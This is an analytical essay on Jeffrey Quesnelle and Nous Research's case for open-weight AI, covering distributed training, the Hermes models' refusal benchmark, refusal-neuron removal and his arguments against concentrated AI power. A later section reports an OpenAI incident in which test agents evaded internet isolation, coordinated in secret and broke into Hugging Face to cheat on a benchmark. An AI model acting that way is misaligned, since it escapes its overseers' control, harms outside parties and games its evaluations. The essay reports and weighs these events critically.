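# Jeffrey Quesnelle's case for open-weight AI models against centralized labs

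## Who Jeffrey Quesnelle is, and his fear that Meta would stop releasing Llama

Jeffrey Quesnelle is a programmer and a co-founder of Nous Research, an AI company in Austin, Texas. He argues that developers should publish AI models so that anyone can download, run and change them, and that it is dangerous to leave the strongest models with a few companies that keep them private. The argument that shaped his company was that people who build on free models depend on whoever gives those models away. In the early years that was mostly Meta, the owner of Facebook, with its Llama models.

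A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training, plus a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Strictly speaking, "open source", the term Quesnelle usually uses, also covers the training code and data. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models this way.

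Training has two stages. A developer first trains a base model on a huge body of text, which takes most of the money and computing power. Post-training then gives the model its behaviour, skills and values. Small groups can afford only post-training, so they start from a base model that someone else has paid for.

### From a Discord server to a company

Quesnelle told the podcast Practical AI in 2026 that he started coding at seven or eight. According to the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*, he has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Michigan and previously worked as director of software development at Intrepid Control Systems, which makes test tools for vehicle electronics, and as principal engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain company.

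Quesnelle told the podcaster Sina Habibian (2025), in *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*, that he came to language models through a hobby project. He wanted a model to write choose-your-own-adventure stories, but the first Llama could handle only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The model attaches a position number to each token, and its training had never included a number above 2,048. Quesnelle halved the numbers, so that the 4,096th token was numbered 2,048 and the model could read about twice as much text. He posted the trick on Reddit and heard from Bowen Peng, who had a more advanced version and later became chief scientist at Nous Research. Quesnelle was then invited to a private Discord server with about 30 researchers who worked on open models. That group became Nous, which incorporated in 2023 with Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra,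 Ryan Teknium and Shivani Mitra as co-founders.

By 2026 Quesnelle was chief technology officer of Nous Research, and Dillon Rolnick was chief executive. Rolnick announced a $90 million funding round in October 2026. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) names Nvidia and Microsoft's venture fund among the investors and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the round valued the company at $1.5 billion. The money will pay for a business version of Hermes Agent, a free program that carries out tasks with whatever model the user picks. Nous had raised $50 million in April 2025, almost all of it from Paradigm, a venture firm specializing in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup* (Schwartz, 2025).

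Quesnelle therefore has a commercial stake in his position. A company whose product lets customers choose among models does better when good free models exist, and a crypto investor has reason to like a training network that runs on a blockchain. Malhotra told Schwartz that the founders had hesitated to add a blockchain and added one only after their research made distributed training look possible.

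### The dependence on Llama

Quesnelle raised this fear in September 2024 on a podcast from the venture firm a16z, *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024). "What if we don't get Llama 4?" he asked. He called the prospect an "existential threat" because the closed labs would keep improving while open developers would be "dead in the water". Nous could not make its own Llama 4 because it did not have 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for training. It did have a community of people willing to lend their graphics processors (GPUs), who were connected only through the internet.

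Six months later he gave Habibian a fuller account. He said he had been worried since before Llama 3. Two or three companies were releasing base models, and all the other open-weight developers built on those. The closed labs had a business that paid for the next model, while the open developers' ability to compete depended on somebody else continuing what he called an "almost economically unsound activity." If Meta's management changed its mind, the open developers would have no way to replace what they had lost.

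So they needed to train base models themselves, and he asked what was stopping them. He ruled out data, because the text that AI companies train on "is basically just the internet". The remaining obstacles were getting GPUs and coordinating them.

The claim about data holds up reasonably well for base models. When Nous later trained one, it used public collections of web text and code. The rest of the diagnosis leaves out the need for skilled researchers, which Quesnelle later acknowledged. On Practical AI he compared top AI researchers, whom rich companies can outbid everyone else to hire, to NFL quarterbacks, and said that "human brains are a piece of it too". A developer can have the data, the GPUs and the network and still make a bad model, as Meta soon did.

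### Training over the internet

Nous's remedy was to train one model on computers in many places. The obstacle is the amount of data they must exchange. In ordinary training, each GPU or group of GPUs processes its own batch of text and computes a gradient, which has one number for each weight in the model, giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. All the machines then pool their gradients before the next step. For a model with 1 billion weights, at 2 bytes per number, the gradient is 2 gigabytes per update. A data center link of 400 gigabits per second carries that in 0.04 seconds. A home connection of 100 megabits per second takes 160 seconds, and a training run has many thousands of steps. If the message were a thousand times smaller, at 2 megabytes, the home connection would take 0.16 seconds.

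Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe a method for shrinking it. One of the co-authors is Diederik Kingma, who co-invented Adam, the most widely used training algorithm of this kind. The method works as follows:

1. Each worker computes its gradient G and adds it to its own momentum M, a running total of past gradients in which old ones slowly fade (M becomes βM + G, with β usually at 0.999).
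2. The worker cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform to each. This rewrites the 4,096 numbers as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns, each with a coefficient for its strength.
3. It sends the other workers only the k largest coefficients in each block, together with their positions.
4. It subtracts some or all of what it has sent from its momentum. Whatever it has not sent stays there and builds up until it is large enough to go out.
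5. Every worker averages the coefficients that arrive, runs the transform backwards to rebuild a full block, and adjusts the weights.

Each wave pattern spans its whole block, so a few coefficients still adjust all 4,096 weights. In the experiments, skipping the transform and sending the largest raw numbers produced worse models. Skipping the subtraction also made the models worse, because the same few components were then selected every round.

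Quesnelle likes to compare DeMo with JPEG, which uses the same transform to shrink photographs. The comparison is imperfect because JPEG consistently discards more of the fine detail, whereas DeMo selects the largest components wherever they occur. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains this difference as a guard against bias building up over a long training run.

Peng and colleagues compared DeMo with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, by training models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 H100s. The table gives their results for the larger model. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending for a short passage. The times are calculated for a 100-megabit connection.

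| Method | Upload per step | Time at 100 Mbit/s | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,416.6 MB | 193 s | 0.43 |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 55.16 MB | 4.4 s | 0.47 |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.89 MB | 0.55 s | 0.44 |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.44 MB | 0.28 s | 0.41 |

The "thousand-to-one" reduction that Quesnelle mentioned to Habibian slightly overstates this paper's result. The saving is about 350-fold with no loss on this test and 700-fold with a small loss. AdamW ran on recommended settings here, and when the researchers tuned it thoroughly on the smaller model, DeMo did slightly worse than AdamW for the same number of steps. The table also counts only uploads. Each worker has to download what all the others send, so the saving shrinks as the group grows. With eight workers and k = 32, uploads fell 128-fold but downloads fell only 16-fold.

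For this reason Peng and colleagues recommend the method for a small number of data centers, each acting as one large worker. Quesnelle conceded a related limit to Habibian. Every participant must hold the entire model in fast memory, and even one of Nvidia's multi-GPU servers is too small for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The remedy began with a crowd of volunteers and their graphics cards, but the mathematics best supports a handful of well-equipped sites that are far apart.

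DisTrO is Nous's name for the family of methods that grew out of DeMo. (The transcript of the Habibian interview garbles the two names as "MoE" and "DRRO".) Psyche, the network that uses these methods, adds two refinements, according to Nous Research. Machines start the next step while the results of the last one are still being sent, and they send only the sign of each coefficient, plus or minus, which shrinks the message by a further factor of more than three. A program on the Solana blockchain, rather than a company's server, keeps the list of participants and assigns the work.

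Strangers on an open network might send back false results, by accident or to sabotage the model. In Psyche's design, some participants repeat the work of others and compare the results. But two machines that do the work correctly never produce exactly the same numbers, so the check needs a tolerance, and a patient attacker could keep false results within it. Nous Research called a practical solution "still an open problem". According to its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, the company planned to screen the computer owners itself for the test network and open it to others later.

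### What happened after Llama 4

Llama 4 did come out, in April 2025, a few weeks after the Habibian interview, but it went badly. A year later, Quesnelle said on Practical AI that Meta had made a few mistakes in the model's architecture, spent $200 million to $400 million on "essentially a paperweight", and then questioned why it was giving models away. The figures and the reading of Meta's motives are his, but what happened was close to what he had feared. Llama stalled, and Meta turned to a new line of models called Muse Spark, which had reached version 1.1 by July 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*).

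Meta returned to open weights about sixteen months after Llama 4, when it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). The model has a permissive licence and can run on a single consumer GPU (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). In early September, Meta would not say whether it would open the weights of its newest large model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Six weeks later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. It would have been hard to plan a product around Meta's intentions during those months, which rather supports Quesnelle's view of dependence on the company.

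He was less accurate about the consequences. Open developers could keep working because Chinese companies had taken Meta's place. Quesnelle told Practical AI that open models were by then coming "exclusively" from China, where firms had found that a strong free release won them publicity and a place among the top developers. That was an overstatement, since Western open-weight models existed, but they were far behind. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would outrank the best Western one without two October releases, Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American startup Reflection AI. He estimates that these releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half.

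Other companies have since released open-weight models. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026). Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026).

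Quesnelle puts most of his hope for Western open models in Nvidia. He told Practical AI that Nvidia had committed "something like" $20 billion to them over several years, and that for once the gift made business sense, since nearly every model runs on Nvidia's chips, whoever trains it. The old argument that giving models away is economically unsound also implies that free models will last where the giver profits from them. That rule is plausible and fits Meta's behaviour, but it also favours Nvidia, which became one of Nous's investors a few months later.

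None of the new supply came from Psyche. The network's largest project was Consilience, a base model with 40 billion parameters that Nous planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls it the largest distributed pre-training run ever, but doesn't state how many tokens it was trained on, and then announces a move "from provability to performance". Consilience showed that the method works at a significant scale, but Nous did not build its later models on it.

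Those still start from other companies' base models. Hermes 3 was a post-trained Llama 3.1, in three sizes. Hermes 4.3 starts from a 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It is still the best evidence for Psyche so far, because Nous Research ran the post-training twice, once in the conventional way and once on 24 Psyche nodes in data centers linked by the open internet. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports equal speed and better test results for the Psyche version. The comparison is the company's own, and it covers post-training, which open developers could already do. The Nous Research blog also lists a programming model built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and a retrained Qwen3.8. Nous depended on Meta in 2023 and now depends largely on Chinese firms. It has more suppliers to choose from, but their reasons for giving models away could lapse as Meta's did.

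Quesnelle now talks about distributed training mostly in the past tense, as something Nous "spent a while looking at". The October 2026 funding is for Hermes Agent, which works with any model. That gives some protection against losing one supplier but doesn't create a new one.

Relying on closed models also carries a risk, because developers can lose access to them. In June 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that developers felt burned after building apps on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and losing it shortly after its release, amid abrupt changes in the Trump administration's AI policy. Some turned to Chinese open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7, which the government could not easily stop them from using unless they did business with it. Fable 5 came back in July, but companies whose products had stopped working could not have known the interruption would be short.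 Downloaded weights prevent such interruptions, since a copy keeps working whatever its maker or a government decides about the next version. But they would not have resolved Quesnelle's worry in 2024, when people already had copies of the existing Llama models and the doubt was whether Meta would release another.

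## The Hermes models and who decides a model's values

A downloaded model also keeps the attitudes its maker trained into it. These affect which requests it refuses and how it describes a protest or a disputed election. Quesnelle thinks the user should choose them. Nous Research calls this aim neutral alignment and tries to put it into practice with its Hermes models.

### "Aligned to you"

In October 2025, Quesnelle said on the TWiT podcast Intelligent Machines that neutrally aligned "really just means aligned to you", according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 841 transcript* (2025). The host, Leo Laporte, replied that Hermes sounded like the place to go for Molotov cocktail instructions. Quesnelle said people could go to Google for those, since the information is already public. He called his position "a free speech argument" and said that a small group that controls information gains power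 over everyone else, as happened before the printing press. He added that the press probably taught more people to make Molotov cocktails too, but he doubted that this made it a net loss for humanity.

TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, an AI-generated article about the episode, credits Quesnelle with saying that big companies claim "balance" while hard-coding viewpoints into their models. He didn't say that in the interview, but he did say that Nous's models would not "kowtow to a corporate line" about what people should look at and think. Laporte brought up Grok, which he thought Elon Musk had promised to free and then tilted to the right. Quesnelle agreed that reversing somebody else's bias does not make a model free.

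The user's main tool is the system prompt, standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. Laporte asked whether users would also have to do their own post-training, and Quesnelle said no. Nous trains Hermes on a great many system prompts, many of them role play, so that it will take on whatever outlook the user describes. His example was a "bleeding heart liberal who lives in Berkeley". Anyone who wants a deeper change can post-train the weights, but that takes skill and hardware most users lack.

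When a user asks a model to play a Berkeley liberal, its picture of Berkeley liberals still comes from the data its developer trained it on. Letting users choose a model's outlook also fits badly with Quesnelle's claim, in the same interview, that the real danger of AI is people using it to isolate themselves in echo chambers, rather than the "sci fi" story of AI destroying humanity. A model that adopts any outlook its user types in would be well suited to creating an echo chamber. The user could also ask it to argue the other side, but few people in an echo chamber are likely to do so.

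### How Nous trained Hermes 4

Nous's *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) contrasts Hermes with closed models that refuse requests on moral grounds, and says that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime." Willison (2024) quotes Nous's statement that Hermes's training data "aggressively encourages" the model to follow system prompts exactly.

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025), which Quesnelle co-wrote, describes the next version, released in August 2025. The two larger models, with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters, start from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the smallest, with 14 billion, starts from Alibaba's Qwen3. Nous trained them on about 5 million examples, of which 3.5 million show the model reasoning at length before it answers. Training the largest model took 71,616 GPU-hours, or roughly 16 days on 192 Nvidia chips.

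Other AI models wrote most of the examples. In the main pipeline, a program takes a passage from the web and has a model turn it into another kind of text, such as a Wikipedia article into a rap song. A model then writes a task based on the new text, and another answers it. A judge model grades the answer on qualities such as coherence, style and tone. Answers that fail go back for revision, and the program discards those that never pass. For tasks with checkable solutions, Nous generated many attempts and kept the ones that reached a verified result.

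Any bias in the models that write or grade the examples can therefore pass into Hermes, even if neither Nous nor the user chose it. Some of the reasoning and answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Nous never had a model grade its own answers, because models tend to rate their own writing more highly, but two different models can still share a bias.

Neutral alignment also depends on the model following the system prompt, and the evidence on that is mixed. When prompted to stop flattering the user, Hermes 4 changed its reasoning, while most other models changed only their polite phrases. When the developers changed the label on the model's turns from "assistant" to "me" and added a suitable system prompt, Hermes often dropped the assistant's manner and talked like a peer. But these are sample conversations that the developers interpreted themselves. On IFEval, a standard test of whether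 a model follows checkable instructions such as a required format, the largest Hermes 4 scored 81.5, against 90.0 for DeepSeek R1 and 91.4 for the largest Qwen3. Adopting a personality is a different skill from following a format, but a model that follows instructions exactly should be good at both.

### What the refusal test measures

Nous's main evidence for neutral alignment is RefusalBench, a test it built. Teknium and colleagues listed 32 kinds of request that leading models usually refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. They used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to classify whether each answer was a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories where a model earns credit for refusing: specific harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

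The table gives results from August 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

| Model | Weights | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | open | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | open | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | open | 34.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 17.7 |
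| Claude Opus 4.1 | closed | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | open | 5.6 |

Hermes 4 405B scored about twice as high as Llama 3.1 405B even without reasoning, so post-training can greatly change what a model will discuss. gpt-oss-120b's low score shows that an open-weight model can refuse more than most closed ones. Users can retrain it, but by default it refuses what OpenAI trained it to refuse.

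When it released the later Hermes 4.3, Nous Research described a top score on this test as "aligned to the user's values". That description reads too much into the score, because the test counts a slanted answer as full cooperation. Qwen3 refused far less than GPT-5 here, yet Nous later found that a newer Qwen model often repeated the Chinese government's version of events. The score is also unstable. The 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 got 39.9 without reasoning and 74.3 with it, though nobody would say that its values had changed between the two runs. A better test of neutrality would give a model opposing system prompts and check whether it served both equally well.

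The three exceptions depart from pure user control. Nous decided that some requests should be refused whatever the user wants, which is sensible and the same kind of decision that closed labs make. The dispute is over where to draw the line and whether the user can move it afterwards.

### Retraining a Chinese model

In November 2026 Nous Research addressed slanted answers by retraining Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, "to reinforce Western values" (*Introducing Arete-27B*, 2026). The company had seen the original model refuse or deflect politically sensitive questions, or answer them in the Chinese Communist Party's terms.

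To measure this, Nous wrote 803 prompts in seven categories: democracy, free speech, official ideology, "state versus free market", schooling, surveillance and personal data, and the environment. Each prompt comes with two to four facts from a dated source and with the official Chinese wording on the subject. Another model, Grok 4.7, graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. It gave each answer two scores:

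- The fact score runs from 0 to 5. An answer that states every required fact gets 5, and one that contradicts any of them gets 0.
- The propaganda score records whether the answer adopts the Chinese state's account as its own. The judge has to quote the offending phrase, and an answer that merely reports the official line doesn't count.

Nous first graded 25 prompts by hand and revised the judge's instructions three times where the judge's grades differed from its own. It also removed any training prompt that overlapped with the test.

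According to PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026), a write-up on a Korean developers' forum, Nous retrained Qwen on about 26.4 million tokens of text, going through them twice. Hermes 4 had needed about a thousand times as much. Qwen learned to imitate example answers from Inkling, an open-weight model by the American company Thinking Machines Lab.

| Model | Fact score (0–5) | Answers with any propaganda |
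|---|---|---|
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 (Chinese) | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Chinese) | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (the original) | 2.32 | 22% |

The number of answers that took the official line fell from about 177 to about 7. The gain in facts is harder to interpret. One contradicted fact reduces an answer's score to zero, so a model that just stops repeating the official version will score higher without having learned anything. GLM 5.3 also stated more of the facts than Arete but still took the official line in 15% of its answers, so knowledge and slant are separate.

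The company made these measurements on its own test, and all the prompts are in English, as PyTorchKR points out. Arete may behave differently in Chinese. Still, the result is good evidence for one part of Quesnelle's case. An outside company found a political slant in a model, removed most of what it could measure, and published the weights, the test and the training data so that others could check the work. Nobody could have done that to a closed model. But a government could use the same method just as cheaply to put its own political line into a Western open-weight model.

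Choosing Western values is hard to reconcile with neutrality. One defence is that removing the government views built into Alibaba's model gives the user a more neutral starting point. But the test checks for only one government's views, so a model that always repeated the White House's account could score zero for propaganda. Western democracies also disagree with one another on "state versus free market".

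Nous gives a different justification when it writes that the leading labs "share a remarkably similar worldview", that AI agents with the same outlook could all fail in the same way, and that labs should make models that fit "their values and worldviews". This is an argument for many developers with different values, whereas neutral alignment was supposed to keep the developer's values out. The argument for variety is easier to defend, because a model needs some default when the system prompt gives no direction, and Nous has never been neutral about everything, since its stated mission is to "advance human rights and freedoms". It can, however, offer a default that it states openly and users can change.

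### What researchers can do with weights

Quesnelle said on the 2025 episode that a researcher who joins a closed lab does work that will "never see the light of day", while one who stays in a university chases grants and still gets told what to study. He wanted funding for a third kind of career. He also summed up the closed labs' approach as "trust me bro" and compared AI safety to computer security, where Linux became secure because anyone could inspect its code.

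Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal activity while it runs, whereas users of a closed service normally see only its output. Nous Research used this access to find small groups of neurons involved in refusals and switch them off. *Thinking Leakage* (2026), a study of models that can answer with or without visible reasoning, uses only public models. It cites a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, "Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction". A direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and researchers can test its role by erasing it and observing what the model does.

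They may not even know which model produced it. Quesnelle returned to Intelligent Machines on June 10, 2026, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. TWiT's *What Makes Hermes Agent Stand Out*, another AI-generated summary, reports his warning that big providers were limiting what researchers could do, sometimes through "silent degradation". The episode's show notes, TWiT's *Google Knows I Love the Pepper Cannon* (2026), list "silent model downgrades" under Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the general practice was public. It still causes trouble for research, because someone who puts 803 questions to such a service and gets some of the answers from a weaker model has measured a mixture of two models.

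Anthropic had a serious reason for caution. In April it had restricted a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a sharp increase in hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the improvement in exploiting software flaws was real. A company can filter requests to its own service, but it can't filter requests to a model whose weights people have downloaded.

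Its terms of use add another limit. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) to build competitors. Without such terms, a rival could copy expensive work for little money. This rule is narrower than a ban on research into open models, but the difference is small for Nous, which makes its models by distillation. Nous used Claude to grade refusals, but it took training answers from the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Inkling.

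### What the weights leave hidden

The comparison with Linux works less well for weights than for code. A programmer can read Linux's source code and see what it will do. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way, and without the training data it is very hard to find out why a model expresses a view or what else it learned. Nous partly concedes this. It cites studies in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when the work appeared to be for an American organization, and says only that it has addressed "a potential root cause". A set of 803 political questions would not show whether a model still writes less secure code in that situation.

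Quesnelle told Laporte that both the Hermes model and its dataset were open source. That is true of Hermes 3. The Hermes 4 report links to the Hermes 3 data, much of which Nous reused, but not to the full Hermes 4 dataset of 5 million examples. Nous did release the Hermes 4 weights, many of the automatic checkers and the answers from its evaluations. It has been more open with smaller projects. It published Arete's training data and released the training environment and logs for the programming model NousCoder-14B.

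All of this covers only post-training. Meta and Alibaba have not published the text they trained Llama and Qwen on, so Nous cannot pass it on. Outsiders therefore cannot look up the data that shaped Qwen3.8-27B's original answers about Chinese politics, though anyone can download the examples that changed those answers.

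## The March 2025 interview: why he distrusts a few labs holding AI

Quesnelle's deeper reason for wanting weights published is fear of what a few people could do with AI if nobody else had it. He set this out in March 2025 in his interview with Sina Habibian, *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*. The argument has five steps:

1. AI is "matrix multiplication, elementary arithmetic, a fundamental property of the universe". Nobody can control arithmetic, so nobody can stop AI.
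2. At some point an AI will be able to improve itself. Whoever gets there first will have a lead like the one the atomic bomb gave the United States after World War II.
3. That leaves two options. One person or group can lock the technology up, and everyone else must "hope the one who gets it is on your side". Or everyone can have it, which is how America treats firearms.
4. Nobody should stake something this important on the character of whoever ends up in charge.
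5. Everyone on the planet should therefore have equal access to "the same level of frontier intelligence". Quesnelle calls this "our safety line", by which he means that open access is Nous's safety policy and not a disregard for safety.

In January 2026, Quesnelle appeared on the investor Raoul Pal's podcast, in an episode titled *URGENT* (2026). Pal's company, Real Vision, wrote in the show's description that Quesnelle thinks nothing can stop the AI race, but wants to ensure "nation-states don't control it through a select few companies". He fears control by a government acting through companies, which is harder to compete with than a company alone. Quesnelle also told Habibian that OpenAI was raising $500 billion or even $5 trillion, sums he compared to the output of whole countries. Very few organizations can raise that much, which also concentrates control of AI.

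### Whether anyone can stop it

Nobody can ban matrix multiplication, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Quesnelle said the atomic bomb was different because it "requires physical materials you can control", but so does a large training run. He had himself said that what open developers lacked was GPUs, and he expected the next global conflicts to involve "access to the ability to make the chips" or the minerals needed to make them. Habibian suggested in passing that GPUs might be controllable the way reactors are, but neither of them pursued the idea.

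Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has built much of his policy on that possibility. In a July 2026 statement, he argued that China makes too few chips to build stronger models than America's, so the United States should stop selling it powerful chips and chipmaking machines. But he complained of "rampant smuggling" and said that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the best American performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Chip controls can probably slow a rival and keep small groups from training the largest models, but they have not kept a determined country far behind.

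Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. But that is no reason to think that nobody could prevent the training of a stronger model next year, or the release of its weights. In the first step of his argument, Quesnelle treats recalling published weights and preventing new models as one problem.

It also fits badly with his third, because if nobody can control AI, no single group can lock it up, and there is less to fear from a monopoly. Read charitably, he means that the ideas spread freely but the chips and the best weights do not. That is plausible, but it makes the future of AI depend on who controls chips and weights, which laws and companies can change.

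### The bomb and the missing middle

The second step looks stronger now than it did in March 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

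No lab has pulled far ahead yet, however. By Amodei's account, the top American labs usually stay within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If self-improvement does take off, a gap of that size could become decisive, as Quesnelle fears. But publishing a model several months after the leader had built its own would then not help much. Others would need equal access at the same time as the leader, and distributed training has not delivered that.

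The history of the bomb also fits his comparison imperfectly. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. It gained enormous influence, but it could not keep the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb. After the monopoly ended, most governments eventually agreed to try to stop the weapon from spreading further. Quesnelle himself asked whether everyone should have atomic bombs, answered "I don't know," and returned to his claim that arithmetic, unlike the bomb, can't be controlled. His choice of guns rather than bombs as the model for AI therefore rests on the first step of his argument, which is the weakest.

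A middle option between one holder and everybody is for several labs to compete while someone outside them has the power to inspect and stop them. Quesnelle would say that this still leaves too few people in charge. He may be right, but he needs to argue against this option, because it is closer to the present situation than either of the two he considers.

### A closed lab fails to contain its models

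In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain dangerous models, though a lab's ability to do so is one reason to leave the strongest models with a few labs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company was testing several models' hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards off to measure it fully. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had tried to cut the models off from the internet, but they got around this. They turned an internal server into a message board where they helped one another, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

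The agents were stuck on very hard problems. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the grader required more, and the whole campaign added nothing to their scores.

An OpenAI team had seen some of this behaviour in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know what it meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and the company admitted its part two days later. It called the incident a "warning shot". Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

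This is good evidence for Quesnelle's distrust. The model reached outsiders even though they could not download it, and the people in charge of it were slow to understand what it was doing. But it is weak evidence for publishing such a model. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, which nobody could have done if the weights had been on thousands of private computers. OpenAI also expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a person running one of those could deliberately leave the safeguards off.

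### The July 2026 letter

Three days after OpenAI's admission, a large group of companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Kimi K3 had alarmed Washington, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, and Nous Research is one of them. The wording is the group's, not Quesnelle's, but part of it is close to what he had told Habibian.

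According to the letter, closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". The intrusion partly supports this, since Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did but could not see that it came from an OpenAI test. These concerns are about AI failing, whereas Quesnelle worries mainly about a lab whose AI works perfectly and whose owners use it to rule everyone else. More suppliers would help with both problems, but a country with ten reliable suppliers of ordinary models could still be powerless against the one company with a self-improving model.

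The letter is also much less radical than Quesnelle's position. It recommends efficient, specialized models for most work and "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems", which would still let closed labs keep selling the strongest models, whereas Quesnelle wanted everyone to have them. He also wanted AI outside the control of any single nation-state, while the signatories want to extend American leadership. The letter's more moderate position probably explains how Google and OpenAI could sign it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that both still depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic, the only leading lab that declined.

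The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The same claim underlies Quesnelle's comparison with guns.

### Whether equal access deters attack

Quesnelle thinks individuals and small groups keep their independence when "everyone knows everyone has them". This deters attackers only if a victim can either identify the attacker and respond, or block the attack. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker alone. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether that model was open or closed.

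Hugging Face did defend itself well, using an open-weight model. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the large quantities of real attack commands they submitted because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, where such work usually takes days, and kept the stolen passwords and keys from leaving the company. This is the best case for Quesnelle's view that wide access makes people safer, although Hugging Face added that it was no argument against safety measures on closed models. OpenAI later admitted the company to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. The programme solves the same problem without publishing weights, but defenders have to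 ask OpenAI for access first.

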